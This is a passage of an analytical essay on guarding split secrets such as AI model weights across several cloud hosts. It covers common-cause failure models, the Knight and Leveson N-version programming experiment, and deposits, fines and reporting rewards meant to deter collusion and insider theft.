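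The four premises describe how one person could compromise two hosts. To see how much a small chance of this matters, suppose a thief needs every share and has a 1% chance per year of stealing each one. If the hosts are independent, the chance of two hosts both losing their shares in the same year is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. With three hosts it is 0.0001%, so the third host makes theft 100 times less likely.

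Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for machines that can fail together, for example because the same crew maintains them. Beta is the fraction of failures that affect all of the machines at once. If beta is 5%, then 5% of each host's 1% risk, or 0.05%, comes from events that compromise every host, and the remaining 0.95% is independent. With two hosts, the chance of losing both shares is 0.05% plus 0.95% of 0.95%, or about 0.059%. With three hosts, the chance of losing all three is about 0.050%.

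With this small amount of common cause, the third host reduces the risk by only about 15%, and more hosts would barely reduce it further. The risk can't fall below 0.05% until the developer deals with the common cause.

But in the beta-factor model, a shared event hits every host. An engineer who moves from one host to another normally links only those two, although careers like Sachin Jain's can link three. If each pair of hosts has a 0.05% chance per year of losing both shares to a person who links them, and nothing links all three, a thief who needs three shares also has to get into the remaining host separately. With a 1% chance of doing that, the yearly chance of getting all three shares is roughly three pairs times 0.05% times 1%, or 0.0015%.

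The number of shares needed to rebuild the secret matters as much as the number of hosts. If the developer adds a third host but still lets any two shares rebuild the secret, a former employee might reach it through any of three pairs of hosts instead of one.

| Yearly chance of losing the secret | Hosts independent | 5% of compromises hit every host | Leavers link pairs of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
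| Two hosts, both shares needed | 0.01% | 0.059% | 0.059% |
| Three hosts, all three shares needed | 0.0001% | 0.050% | about 0.0015% |
| Three hosts, any two shares enough | 0.03% | 0.077% | about 0.18% |

Adding a third host is therefore a good defence against leavers if the thief needs its share, but it increases the risk of theft if the thief doesn't. However, if all three shares are required, the developer loses the secret when any one host loses its share.

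Customer access comes closer to making every host fail together. An engineer at the developer may have accounts at every host, and one person's cloud account apparently controlled all of Multichain's servers. Adding a host gives little protection against such a person, because the developer will probably give them an account there too.

The 5% is only an illustration, and estimates of the risk from staff who move between hosts depend heavily on the assumptions. Suppose 1.5 people move each year, as in the earlier example, one in 20 of them keeps a credential that still reaches the old share, one in 1,000 would steal, and all of them can reach the share at the new host. Multiplying these gives a 0.0075% chance of theft per year, slightly less than the 0.01% chance that thieves break into both hosts independently.

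This multiplication assumes that thieves are no more likely than anyone else to keep a credential, but someone planning a theft would try to keep one. If every would-be thief succeeded, the yearly chance would be 0.15%, which is 20 times the earlier result and 15 times the chance of two independent break-ins. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and no study of cloud staff supports any particular number. Still, the comparison suggests that a host should worry less about its average rate of forgotten credentials than about whether a determined employee could create one that nobody would find.

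### Separately written programs that failed together

The common-cause model would matter little if organisations that work separately also failed independently. Software engineers once hoped to rely on such independence in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system accepts the majority's answer. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

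Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 trial cases, then ran all 27 on one million random cases.

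The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

Some pairs of programs were far from independent. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have failed together on about two cases, but they did so on 325. Other pairs never failed together.

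The students had made similar mistakes because parts of the problem were hard. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the chosen point can be at the end or in the middle. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

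The experiment used students, one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted. Supporters of the technique criticised the work. Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described the experiment inaccurately.

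For a split secret, the experiment is good evidence against assuming that two hosts are independent merely because they have different owners and staff. The students at the two universities had no colleagues in common, so the experiment is not evidence about staff who move between hosts. Shared staff would add to a common cause that probably exists anyway, and a developer that compared only the hosts' staff lists would miss the rest of that cause.

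The experiment may also understate the danger from such mistakes. Its test cases were random, whereas a thief who finds a flaw at one host will deliberately try it at the other.

### Deposits, fines and rewards

Some researchers have tried to make collusion unprofitable. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) considers a customer who gives the same calculation to two clouds and compares the answers. The clouds could save money by agreeing on a made-up answer. To prevent this, the customer requires both to pay deposits under a contract designed to make each better off betraying the other.

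The cloud providers can respond with their own contract that penalizes whichever one breaks their agreement. The paper shows that if this penalty is large enough, colluding again becomes the best choice for both. The customer therefore has to account for this possible side agreement when designing the payments.

Using two clouds protects the secrecy of data less well than the correctness of calculations. If one cloud returns a wrong answer, the customer can detect the problem because the two answers differ, but copying one cloud's share of a secret creates no mismatch for the customer to notice.

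The required penalty also depends on how long the stolen secret remains useful. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, studied groups of servers that jointly hold a decryption key and could sell it. They proved that a penalty deters the sale only if it at least equals the total value of everything the buyer can read with that key, now and later.

In their example, each period's data is worth $50,000, and the sellers value each later period at 95% of the one before. A penalty of $50,000 is enough if the key works for only one period. If it works for four, the penalty must be about $185,000, and if it never expires, $1 million. When investigators have only a 40% chance of tracing the leak, a $500,000 fine amounts to an expected penalty of $200,000, which is enough for the four-period key but not the permanent one.

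Stolen model weights are more like the permanent key, because the thief can keep running the model and the developer can't cancel the copy. If a copied model is worth $5 million a month and stays competitive for a year, it is worth $60 million in total. With a 40% chance of tracing the theft, the fine would have to be $150 million. Lin and colleagues treat such a figure as a minimum for data that nobody ever intends to release, because one leak can also open older material. For example, a stolen encryption key might open earlier models that the developer encrypted with it.

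A hyperscaler could put up $75 million as its half of the deposit, though it would probably charge for the risk. A neocloud might refuse. Few engineers could pay that much, and raising a fine beyond what a person could ever pay does not deter them further. That leaves the threat of prison, but Ding's sentence of just under a year for stealing Google's AI secrets may seem light next to a payment of several million dollars.

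Lin and colleagues' model treats each holder of a share as one party that decides whether to leak. An engineer who takes two shares makes that decision alone, and the hosts that lose their deposits may not have known about it. The penalty could still help if the contract makes a host pay whenever its share leaks, whether or not its managers were involved. The host would then have a strong financial reason to cancel old credentials, limit the number of privileged staff and lock its operators out of customers' data.

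Such a contract would be hard to enforce. If a secret needs both of two shares and a copy of it turns up for sale, either both shares leaked or the thief got the whole secret from the developer. Each host would argue that it came from the developer, who may be unable to disprove this, having also held the complete secret.

A host could pay individual employees who report a former colleague's request for access. In the earlier example, a leaver who asked one friend after another succeeded one time in seven. If a reward doubled each friend's chance of reporting the request, the leaver would succeed one time in 13. The reward would not hinder an engineer with working logins at both hosts.
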